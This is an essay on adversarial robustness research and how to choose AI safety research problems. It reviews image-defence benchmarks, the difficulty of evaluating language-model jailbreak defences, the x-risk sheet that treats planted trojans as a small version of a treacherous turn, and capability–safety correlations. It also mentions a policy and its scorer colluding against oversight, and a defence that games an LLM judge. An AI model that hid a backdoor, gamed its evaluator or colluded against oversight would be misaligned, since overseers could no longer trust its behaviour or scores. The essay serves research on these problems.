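| Year | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Extra training pictures |
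|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Photographs |
| 2020 (October) | 65.87% | 91.10% | Photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025 (not on RobustBench) | 74.97% | 95.76% | Synthetic |

The 2024 entry is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The last figure, which seems to be the highest published so far, is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. They reported a gain of 3.9 points over the leader, but the leader they used was the 2023 entry. Their gain over the 2024 entry is about 1.3 points.

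The record rose by nearly 22 points between the first entry and October 2020, and by about 9 points since then. The later gain is still meaningful, especially as 100 per cent may be out of reach. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which accuracy levelled off near 90 per cent as networks and training sets grew, partly because some of the attacked pictures also fool people. If 90 per cent is the ceiling, researchers have closed a little over a third of the gap that remained in October 2020.

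It is less clear that they closed it by understanding the problem better. Wu and colleagues raised a network's score from 71.3 to 74.97 per cent by making it larger and training it five times as long. When they increased the share of synthetic pictures in the training set from zero to 90 per cent, accuracy under a simpler attack rose from about 57 per cent to about 74.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, removed these advantages. They compared more than twenty methods of adversarial training, most designed to be fast, using the same modest network and no extra images. The method of Mądry and colleagues, with the network's weights averaged during training, scored 50.5 per cent on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack. Several newer methods came within a point of that, and one reached 50.1 per cent in less than half the training time. That is real progress in training speed, but it looks very different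 from a climb to 75 per cent. Pan and Yao complain that researchers can't tell from public rankings whether a better score comes from a better method or just from more computing and data.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design and found a substantial gap.

### Carlini's warning

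Carlini told the alignment researchers to treat all this as a cautionary tale. The talk included a recording of an attack on a defence that had just appeared at a top computer-security conference. The defended network was 92 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack, accuracy rose to 100 per cent on the pictures tested. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. The authors had noticed the strange result and offered an explanation for it in their paper.

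Carlini anticipated the reply that a field should be judged by its best work, and showed a graph of the CIFAR10 record. In 2020, steady progress seemed likely to bring the record to about 90 per cent by the time of the talk. Instead it had "plateaued", after some nine thousand papers on a task that any five-year-old can do. Going by the figures above, "slowed sharply" would be fairer, but the later gains came largely from extra data and computing, so they do little to support the field's case.

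Carlini therefore advised researchers to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that can't be solved without solving adversarial examples as well. He considered attackers because they show the worst case. If a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. But a researcher who promises that no input will cause a failure has to solve adversarial examples in addition to the new problem.

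This is good advice about where a newcomer is likely to get results, but it doesn't mean the avoided problems are unimportant. Protecting a reward model from a system trained to exploit it seems to include the problem of adversarial examples, and someone may have to do it anyway. The advice fits better with FAR.AI's preference for alignment methods that still work when the proxy has exploitable errors. A newcomer could study how to limit the damage from those errors without first eliminating them.

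### Language models are harder to score

Attackers can often get a language model to do things that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers began to propose defences against this too. In 2025, two groups warned that this research was about to repeat the past decade under worse conditions.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame the earlier failures on a narrow pursuit of better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. They count more than 50 defences from top conferences that later attacks broke. Everyone at least agreed that an image model was wrong if it labelled a panda as a gibbon, but people disagree about whether a particular answer from a language model is harmful, and developers train their models to different standards. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted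 text as a security failure, even for models that do it when nobody is attacking them, so the score mixes how well a model resists attack with how its developers wanted it to behave.

Some of the old checks no longer work either. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the test. Automatic attacks on language models often fell well short of 100 per cent even when the model had no special defence, so a failed attack was little evidence that a defence worked. Re-testing is also more expensive, and Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer outsiders to do it, although outside re-testing is what exposed the image defences.

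Rando, Zhang and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They are particularly worried about using one language model to judge the answers of another. The judge makes mistakes, and an attack may fool both it and the model under test. A defence could even run the same judge internally and block every answer it marks as unsafe. That defence would get a perfect score while letting through every harmful answer the judge fails to recognize.

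After the talk, someone asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, since text uses a limited set of words while each pixel can vary continuously. Carlini thought it might be, but that it would be hard to know if anyone had succeeded, because nobody yet knew how to check a language-model defence as they could an image defence.

Both groups suggest working on smaller problems with clear answers. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The researchers who set the task know that a solution exists, and anyone can check whether an attack has found the key. Rando and colleagues would still welcome work on vaguer problems when it exposes a serious danger in a real system. But they want authors to state whether that is their aim or whether they are trying to advance scientific understanding, so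 that readers can judge the paper by that aim.

### Were the attackers too strong?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame the opposite fault. In their view, researchers let attackers assume far too much, including full access to the network and unlimited attempts, and then required defences to be almost perfect. Reviewers who have seen so many defences fail suspect every new one, even without evidence of a flaw, and authors lose the motivation to improve their work. Attack papers face less scrutiny. For example, one proposed attack on a hospital's monitoring system required a member of staff to know about tens of thousands of record requests a week, but Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor would see about 140.

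They recommend defending the whole system instead of an isolated network. An attacker who has to test many slightly different versions of a picture on the real system will create a suspicious pattern. In one experiment, they attacked an adversarially trained network 100 times while a detector looked for near-identical pictures among the last 50 it had received. The detector caught 93 of the attacks. When the attacker sent 35 ordinary pictures between attempts, it caught 75, and with longer gaps the attacker nearly always succeeded. Much of practical security works by making attacks slower and more work to carry out, and the detector still did that when it failed to catch the attacker.

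This argument is strong for a company that runs a spam filter, but weaker as an explanation of why defences failed. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and the one that Carlini broke with a single character, had all passed review at leading conferences. Reviewers who demanded near-perfection would have caught some of them.

It also doesn't apply well to the alignment reason for studying robustness. During training, a system that learns from a reward model tries an enormous number of answers and receives a score for each, so its developers can't block it for making too many attempts. Assumptions that are too generous for a thief or a spammer therefore describe this system fairly well.

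### What the feedback test should require

Image robustness had a measurable goal from the start, yet thousands of researchers spent years on defences that didn't work. A bridge problem needs a measurable goal, because without one nobody can settle disputes about whether a defence has failed. But it also needs a check that participants can't easily pass, accidentally or deliberately, without making real progress.

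Someone other than the author should run the check, knowing exactly how the method works, and the result should remain open to stronger attacks later. Comparisons should hold data and computing fixed, or at least report them, so that gains from using more of either aren't mistaken for gains from a better idea. The most secure check is a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer. One network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24 per cent, and the best attack leaves it with 32.64 per cent, so its true accuracy under attack is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Unfortunately, it labels only 44.73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

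Finally, rewards have to depend on whether a result passes the check. RobustBench lists a paper from a leading 2020 conference whose defence has an accuracy of 0.26 per cent under attack. The paper was published before the ranking existed, and it kept its place in the conference despite finishing near the bottom. Conferences could instead ask for an independent attack before accepting a defence. If Carlini's estimate of two days is right, attacking thirteen image defences would take one expert about five working weeks, which is little time compared with the work that other researchers might build on a false result. An organiser who offers prizes for a bridge problem can likewise hold back the money until outsiders have had time to try to break the winning entry.

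These requirements favour simple, artificial tasks, which can be less relevant to real systems. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on a simplified task may create a false sense of security about those systems. A task in which a model hides a key is easy to score for much the same reason as an 8/255 limit, and researchers could spend another decade getting better at that task alone. One safeguard is to occasionally test the most successful methods on the messier problem the task is meant to represent, as Kang and colleagues did when they tested networks trained on small pixel changes against fog and snow.

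## A risk questionnaire applied to adversarial training

It took years of work to find the faults in image robustness research. The most explicit checklist for finding such faults earlier, when choosing a new bridge problem, is the x-risk sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The sheet has fifteen questions for a paper's authors about how the paper affects existential risk from AI. Seven need written answers, and the other eight are checkboxes where a tick is a warning.

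Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet themselves for five existing papers as examples, including the paper on adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues.

### The fifteen questions

In questions 1 to 4, which cover relevance, authors explain how their work is supposed to reduce existential risk, which failures it would prevent directly, and which background conditions it would improve, such as safety culture or the cost of a safety feature. They also describe a future in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial. The questionnaire covers such distant effects partly because early choices are hard to undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

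Questions 5 to 8 are checkboxes about whether the result will last and whether anyone will use it. Questions 9 to 14 are about spillover into general capabilities. Two of these need written answers, one on how the work improves safety more than capabilities and the other on how it might hasten capabilities or existential risk anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika included the second to make authors argue against their own work. Question 15 is for clarifications.

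| Box | Authors tick it if | Why it is a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | The findings need strong theoretical assumptions or finely tuned settings, or nobody has shown them on leading-edge tasks or models | Plausible ideas are common in this field, so an untested one is worth little |
| 6. Problem difficulty | No practical system could plausibly ever do the task much better than people | Human-level AI may make the work obsolete |
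| 7. Human unreliability | The approach depends strongly on hand-made features, expert supervision or reliable people | Hand-built methods tend to lose to general ones, and people make mistakes |
| 8. Competitive pressures | The approach costs a lot of general capability or economic value | Developers may not use it unless regulation forces them to |
| 11. General tasks | The work advances tasks that capability researchers already study | Spillover is likely |
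| 12. General goals | The work helps with prediction, efficiency, planning or a similar broad ability | Spillover is likely |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | Teaching a machine the skill may mean making it smarter |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | The safety gain comes with, or from, a gain in other capabilities | Researchers have other ways to improve safety |

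The reasoning behind the problem-difficulty box is that if people already do a task about as well as possible, an AI system that matches people will too. A special method invented for weaker systems would then add nothing.

### Two ticks for adversarial training

In the written answers, Hendrycks and Mazeika base the paper's relevance on protecting a proxy from a system that exploits its mistakes. They concede that a limit on pixel changes may be the wrong limit for proxies, but say that adversarial training could still work there "given a suitable distance metric". Their argument depends on that condition, and nobody has such a metric for a proxy for human values. The form has no box for a missing step like this, so a researcher can mention it without saying how to address it.

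Hendrycks and Mazeika left all four spillover boxes blank. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training take considerably more computation, so it seems unlikely to speed up AI. As a counterargument, they mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They considered this a one-off gain and did not count it because it was not part of the paper by Mądry and colleagues.

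The first tick is for problem difficulty. The sheet gives no reason for it, but the sheet for another paper, *Jiminy Cricket*, suggests a likely one. *Jiminy Cricket* tests whether programs behave morally in text adventure games. Its sheet has the same tick because people labelled all the scenarios and so can evidently avoid the harmful actions. Similarly, people decide what an altered picture shows, so a classifier can't do better than always agreeing with them.

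For a bridge problem, this tick is a warning that newcomers may spend years on a weakness that human-level systems won't have. But the warning assumes that a system as capable as people in general will also match them at this particular task. There was already reason to doubt that in 2022, when Hendrycks and a co-author wrote in the fifth post of the Pragmatic AI Safety series that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness, and that no model was as robust as a person even on handwritten digits. If they were right, human performance is the ceiling, but ordinary progress doesn't reach it and the problem persists. Ticking the box only identifies the ceiling, so someone has to test successively stronger systems to find out whether they are approaching it without special effort.

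The tick also applies to the image version of the problem. A proxy that has to judge plans too complicated for people to assess could, in principle, judge them better than people do. Bringing the problem closer to alignment might therefore remove the tick, but correct labels would be harder to get.

The second tick is for competitive pressures. Judging by the CIFAR10 results from Mądry and colleagues, a company that adopted their method would get more than two and a half times as many errors on ordinary images, in return for protection against an attacker it may never face. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most image classifiers in real use are not adversarially trained. They treat a tick here as evidence that a method isn't viable without firm regulation.

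Newcomers can still do useful work on a problem with this box ticked, because it gives them an easily measured drawback to reduce. But they should expect their solutions to stay in research papers until that drawback is much smaller.

The loss of accuracy counts in the method's favour in one half of the questionnaire and against it in the other. A method that makes systems less accurate doesn't advance capabilities, but few people will use it for the same reason. This makes the blank spillover boxes less impressive. A method that adds protection without affecting anything else would be better.

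### The sheet for trojan detection

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a secret trigger, then reliably misbehaves. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sheet for *Neural Cleanse*, a method that searches for patterns that could trigger a trojan. The patterns it recovers don't look like the original triggers, but their effects are similar enough that researchers can use them to detect a trojan and help train it away.

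The sheet for trojan detection has neither of the two ticks that adversarial training received. Even in today's networks, unaided people can't find a trojan by studying the internal numbers, so the ability to find one won't arrive automatically with human-level AI. Searching a finished network also doesn't make it less accurate. One possible harm Hendrycks and Mazeika mention is that reliable detectors could lead armies to trust AI more and use it in weapons, though they think armies would have strong reasons to do that anyway.

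The relevance of trojans, like that of adversarial examples, depends on an analogy. Hendrycks and Mazeika call trojans a "microcosm" of the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. They prefer such small versions to maximally realistic ones because a problem with too many futuristic conditions may be too hard for current methods, and researchers working on it can't quickly discard bad ideas. They acknowledge in their sheet that the work could turn out irrelevant if real hidden behaviour is very different from planted trojans. Hendrycks notes that most planted trojans just change a label, while real hidden behaviour may be more complex, and that a system may hide it in ways that people who plant trojans wouldn't think of.

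Trojan detection seems more likely than adversarial training to lead researchers toward alignment. Once a method works on classifiers, the natural next step is to try it on agents that carry out plans, where the hidden behaviour could be a plan the designers don't know about. Detecting such a plan is an alignment problem, unlike devising the next attack on an image defence.

The five completed sheets came out as follows in the latest version of the paper:

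| Paper | What it contributes | Boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | A defence against small changes to images | Problem difficulty, competitive pressures |
| *Jiminy Cricket* | 25 text games that score the morality of actions | Problem difficulty |
| *Outlier Exposure* | Better detection of unusual inputs | Correlation with general aptitude |
| *Neural Cleanse* | Detection and removal of trojans | Human unreliability |
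| *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* | A proof about when agents seek power | Competitive pressures |

That is six ticks out of a possible forty, and only one in the twenty boxes about spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika chose papers that they thought reduced risk, so a low count is unsurprising, but they could easily have marked some boxes differently. They ticked human unreliability for *Neural Cleanse* without giving a reason, although the method needs only a small set of clean examples. They left the same box blank for *Jiminy Cricket*, in which people annotated every game by hand, because the methods don't rely on people once they are running. The work on *Jiminy Cricket*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, also included modifying a popular software library so that a language model could generate text faster. They concede on the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities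 research". But they left the general-goals box blank, even though it mentions efficiency, because other tools already gave similar speedups.

Each choice is defensible, but two careful people could fill in the same questionnaire differently, so a difference of one tick between two problems means very little.

### Three dots, one dot, two dots

The sheet assesses a single paper. To choose between whole problems, Hendrycks and Mazeika use three factors. Importance is how much risk would disappear if researchers made substantial progress. Neglectedness is how little people have explored the problem. Tractability is how much progress additional resources would probably bring. They rate twelve problems from one to three dots on each factor and describe the ratings as rough estimates.

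Adversarial robustness has three dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. Hendrycks explains the first rating by saying that safe superintelligence requires very high reliability, which is impossible without robustness. The post also records an objection that the system being trained and the model that scores it may cooperate if they can reason about each other, in which case hardening the scorer against attack achieves nothing. Neglectedness gets only one dot because many researchers already work on the topic. By 2022 one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had little more than 1,000. Some parts of the subject were still neglected, including unforeseen attacks and the robustness of very large systems. The two dots for tractability mean that researchers can start on the problems immediately,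 but progress is slow.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise considering the product of the three factors. If each dot counts as one, adversarial robustness gets 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, which places it tenth of the twelve. Trojans get 12. Honest AI, which studies how to make models output only what they hold to be true, gets 18, the highest score. The dots are too coarse for fine comparisons, but a threefold difference suggests that in 2022 one more researcher would have done more good outside adversarial robustness.

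That conclusion applies to a single additional researcher. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the framework is a poor guide for whole research communities, influential thinkers or grantmakers, because if everyone leaves a crowded problem, it becomes neglected. The designer of a bridge problem is in the same position as a grantmaker. If the problem attracts five hundred people, it will no longer be neglected, and the rating used to choose it will be out of date.

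Neglectedness is also an awkward criterion for bridge problems because of the skills they require. Hendrycks and Mazeika say one sign of a neglected problem is that most researchers lack the skills for it. A bridge problem has to suit the skills newcomers already have, so good ones will tend to look less neglected. The best candidates are probably problems that need common skills but that few people have thought of as safety work. Trojans were an example in 2022. Hendrycks noted that people didn't commonly associate the subject with safety and saw a chance to steer it in that direction.

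### Moving along the line and lifting it

The most useful part of the framework may be a plot about anomaly detection, which means recognizing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of various ordinary image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against their AUROC as anomaly detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random unusual input a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gets 50 per cent and a perfect detector gets 100.

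The points form a rising line, so more accurate classifiers are generally better at noticing anomalies, even when nobody has tried to make them so. If the line predicts a score of α + βa for a classifier with accuracy a, then a classifier that actually scores s has a differential gain of

d = s − (α + βa)

Building a more accurate classifier raises s, but it only moves the point up along the line and leaves d at zero. A safety method has to move the point above the line. The plot includes methods that do this, which is good evidence that safety can improve independently of capability, at least for this problem. The plot also suggests that waiting for better models wouldn't be enough, because if the line continued to perfect accuracy, the detection score would still be only about 88 per cent.

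Adversarial training passes this check easily. It raises robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy, so the point moves up and to the left on a plot like the one for anomaly detection. Hendrycks claims more generally that nearly all robustness methods for images fail to improve accuracy on unaltered images.

The claim is weaker for text. Training language models on automated attacks doesn't improve general capabilities much, but Hendrycks reports that training on adversarial examples written by people does seem to. Moving a robustness problem from images to text to make it more relevant may therefore introduce capabilities spillover that the image version didn't have.

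Comparing one model before and after training also misses any effects the work has outside that model. The faster text generation in *Jiminy Cricket* would not have shown up on a plot of morality against game scores, but other people could use it for any purpose.

### Objections to avoiding spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities, and they reply to three objections. The most serious is that researchers can study some safety problems only in more capable models. They predict that other people will build those models anyway. Companies did, but safety researchers also need access to the models, and Hendrycks observed that academics rarely studied robustness in large systems because they couldn't afford the computing. The reply therefore works well for problems that newcomers can study on small or public models, but poorly if they would have to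 train a leading model.

Another objection is that a team with the best motives should build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably hold a large lead, and add that spending the same resources on safety research might reduce risk more. They offer no evidence for either point, but the burden of proof is surely on the team that wants to race. The objection is about companies, and gives a graduate student no reason to prefer a bridge problem with high spillover.

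The last objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security, so companies release dangerous systems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many companies had no credible safety effort, and that the field should guard against this problem later. In doing so, they conceded the point for any company that does have a credible effort. Image defences make the worry more concrete, because dozens of them didn't provide the protection claimed in the papers that introduced them. A company that trusted one of these defences would have been worse off than one that knew it had no defence.

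### What a completed sheet can establish

A defence that doesn't work could also do well on the questionnaire. The researchers whose defence Carlini broke by changing one character could have left the competitive-pressures box blank, because their network was still highly accurate on ordinary pictures. Their defence would have looked like a better contribution than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which worked but involved trade-offs. The result-fragility box comes closest to a safeguard, but it covers assumptions, settings and leading-edge models. Authors don't have to report whether anyone else has tried to break the method.

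The sheet also has no pass mark. Hendrycks and Mazeika state at the top that no single response decides whether work is relevant to existential risk, and they don't say how many ticks are too many or which ones matter most. This is reasonable for a tool meant to provoke thought, but a funder can't use the sheet to rank proposals without first deciding how much spillover to accept for a given amount of protection.

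The relevance questions are easy to satisfy. In an early completed sheet, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that better forecasts could improve decisions, that better decisions lower the risk of conflict, and that less conflict means less pressure to turn AI into weapons. Each step is plausible, but these answers don't estimate how large any of the effects would be. With enough steps, a researcher could connect almost any AI paper to existential risk. If conferences required the sheet from everyone, many researchers with nothing to say about safety would have to invent a connection to it.

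The form at least puts the argument in writing, so critics can attack a particular step. Without it, researchers can describe the same project as safety work to one funder and as capability work to another, without having to defend either description. The form would probably help most if funders asked for it only from projects that already claim to be about safety, and had a sceptic fill out a second copy.

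There is little sign that the form has spread far beyond its designers. Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote the forecasting paper. Their ideas have spread further. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from other publications, includes their paper among its sources, though cataloguing the risks they describe doesn't require anyone to answer the fifteen questions.

The questionnaire's largest gap, for choosing a bridge problem, is that it doesn't cover what happens to the people who work on the problem. The sheet for adversarial training lists "field-building through creating a metric" as an indirect benefit, but doesn't require evidence that the resulting field went on to study alignment. Hendrycks clearly cared about recruitment. In the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that a few researchers devoted to existential risk couldn't make all the necessary improvements,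 and that the community would fail to grow if it sneered at people working on problems such as adversarial examples.

Welcoming those people doesn't ensure that they learn why the problem matters. Hendrycks explained that the 2021 list of problems for machine-learning researchers left out a full discussion of existential risk because much of its academic audience wouldn't have been receptive. A student could solve a robustness problem from that list without ever encountering the argument about proxies. Filling in an x-risk sheet would at least require the student to write that argument down.

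## Comparing safety benchmarks with general capability: what would scale solve anyway?

The x-risk sheet has a box for safety gains that come with gains in other capabilities, but authors decide for themselves whether to tick it. Ren and colleagues tried to settle such questions by measurement. They ranked dozens of models by general capability and found that the more capable ones also scored better on about half of the popular safety benchmarks they checked.

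A developer can raise its score on one of those benchmarks just by training a larger model. Safetywashing means presenting that kind of improvement as progress on safety. It can happen without dishonesty. Ren and colleagues point out that people tend to treat whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research, and that researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe their work that way.

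Comparing safety benchmarks with general capability mainly helps researchers judge whether a problem will persist. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) advised people to work on safety problems "that aren't solved with scale", meaning larger models trained with more data and computing power. The title borrows from an essay by Richard Sutton, who observed that methods that can use more computing power keep outperforming methods designed for a fixed amount.

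### From twelve tests to one correlation

Ren and colleagues began with twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They ran the tests on 26 chat models, which developers have trained to hold conversations, and separately on 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. The tests use different scales, so the researchers converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that test.

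They then combined the twelve scores into one. If Bᵢⱼ is the adjusted score of model i on test j, the model's capability score is

Cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Ren and colleagues chose the weights, w, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. Of all the sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, they used the one that spreads the models' totals most widely, which is called the first principal component. A test gets a larger weight the more closely its ranking of the models matches the other tests' rankings. With only two tests that broadly agree, each weight would be about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. A commenter on the post by adamk and colleagues asked why they hadn't simply averaged the tests. Adam Khoja, a co-author who posts as adamk, replied that this would probably give very similar results.

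This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among chat models and 78.3 per cent among base models. Ranking the base models by this score gives almost the same order as ranking them by the amount of computing used to train them, so the score is a reasonable stand-in for scale.

The last step is to compare the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer. Spearman's rank correlation does this with a single number. For n models without ties,

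ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five imaginary models, ranked from 1 (least capable or least safe) to 5 (most):

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test P | d² | Rank on safety test Q | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
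| Total | | | 2 | | 36 |

Since n(n² − 1) is 120, test P has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. More capable models are safer on it, except that the top two are in reverse order. Test Q has a correlation of 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, and the most capable model is the least safe.

Ren and colleagues call this number the capabilities correlation and write 0.9 as 90 per cent. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Their own capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. A safety benchmark in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 per cent as low.

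### Opposite results under the same label

Adversarial robustness benchmarks had some of the highest correlations with general capability and some of the negative ones. For images, Ren and colleagues measured capability by ImageNet accuracy. The language results are for chat models.

| Benchmark | Source of the difficult inputs | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
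| ANLI | Questions about whether one sentence follows from another, written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes that mislead earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions, with stronger attacks on newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get past a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
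| GCG | Strings of text found with gradients | −28.4% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8/255, calculated for each network | −41.8% |

ImageNet-A and the gradient attack both test "adversarial robustness" in image classifiers, yet their correlations with general capability are almost 140 points apart. The photographs in ImageNet-A are adversarial only in that someone selected them because a classifier got them wrong. They show ordinary things, so a classifier that is better at recognizing things gets more of them right. The gradient attack is computed separately for each network, so even a better classifier faces an attack fitted to its own weaknesses.

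The same explanation works for ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool models that newer ones have since overtaken. It also helps explain AdvGLUE. Ren and colleagues found a 61.7 per cent correlation with general ability for the ordinary versions of its language tasks, so adding typos and paraphrases did nothing to separate the benchmark from that ability.

It doesn't fully explain the jailbreaks, because those prompts were also fixed in advance and developed against other models. The difference in scoring probably matters too. ANLI scores a model on whether it answers correctly, while a jailbreak test scores it on not giving harmful help, and a more capable model can give more of that help if it complies. The base models' results support this explanation. They had no chat training to teach them to refuse, and their correlation on the human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 per cent.

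In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89 per cent used predefined, fixed data. In 81 per cent, the designers tested only for dangers they already knew about, and only two benchmarks looked for wholly unforeseen ones. Yu and colleagues chose benchmarks by keyword search and stopped when new ones no longer showed new patterns, so they ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. They repeat the warning that a safety score may mostly reflect capability, but they didn't calculate capabilities correlations themselves. A fixed test can measure something other than capability, as the jailbreaks show, but it can't show whether a new attack would still work on the improved model.

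The −41.8 per cent for the gradient attack is easy to misread because it comes from a different set of networks than the ImageNet-A figure. For ImageNet-A, Ren and colleagues tested 63 standard classifiers, from small, old networks to large, modern ones. For the gradient attack, they tested adversarially trained networks and one ordinary network for comparison. Of the 64 networks they list, 52 are versions of four designs, and the versions differ mostly in the perturbation budget used in training. Training with a larger budget tends to make a network more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures, which alone can produce a negative correlation.

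The results from Kang and colleagues, given earlier, show how strong the effect can be. As the training budget rises from 0 to 32, the five networks rank 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 on ordinary accuracy and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on resisting small pixel changes. The correlation of −0.9 comes from changing the budget, not the size of the networks, so the figure of −41.8 per cent is not good evidence that larger networks are more fragile. A direct test would keep the training budget fixed and vary the size. Wu and colleagues' results with a larger network suggest that size would then help somewhat. Scale seems to improve robustness once someone has decided to train for it, but this doesn't show that scale would solve the problem by itself.

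### Choosing the metric

Even on the same set of questions, the correlation can depend on how researchers calculate the score. Calibration is one example. A well-calibrated language model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives answers with 70 per cent confidence.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

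Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

The first part is the calibration error, squared and averaged. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is badly off. Consider two models that each give every answer with the same confidence:

| | Confidence | Share right | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
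| Modest model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident model | 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

The modest model is perfectly calibrated, but the overconfident one has a much better Brier score because it is more capable. The square root of the Brier score's calibration term alone is the RMS calibration error, which is 0 for the modest model and 0.09 for the overconfident one, correctly ranking the modest model as better calibrated.

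Across real models, the Brier score had a correlation with accuracy of 95.5 per cent for language and 98.5 per cent for images, compared with 20.1 and 15.2 per cent for RMS calibration error. Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models, but accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, however, the correlation for RMS calibration error among chat models was 47.9 per cent, above the paper's limit for "low". It fell to −7.0 per cent after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence.

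A test of AI agents has the same difficulty. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a language model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of

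2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models tested. On the same records and answers, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on the second measure, so its low correlation alone doesn't make it better. Anyone who reports a low capabilities correlation should therefore explain why the metric makes sense on other grounds.

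### What a high correlation leaves open

A high correlation may mean that larger models will solve the problem. It may also mean that the benchmark misses the problem. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's answers match human preferences. They don't conclude that scale will solve alignment. If the failures that worry people persist in more capable models, then benchmarks like MT-Bench aren't capturing them. (They also found high correlations for two question sets used in research on scalable oversight.)

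These two readings lead to different advice. If scale will solve a problem, newcomers should work on something else. If the benchmark is flawed, the problem remains, and writing a better benchmark might itself be a good bridge problem.

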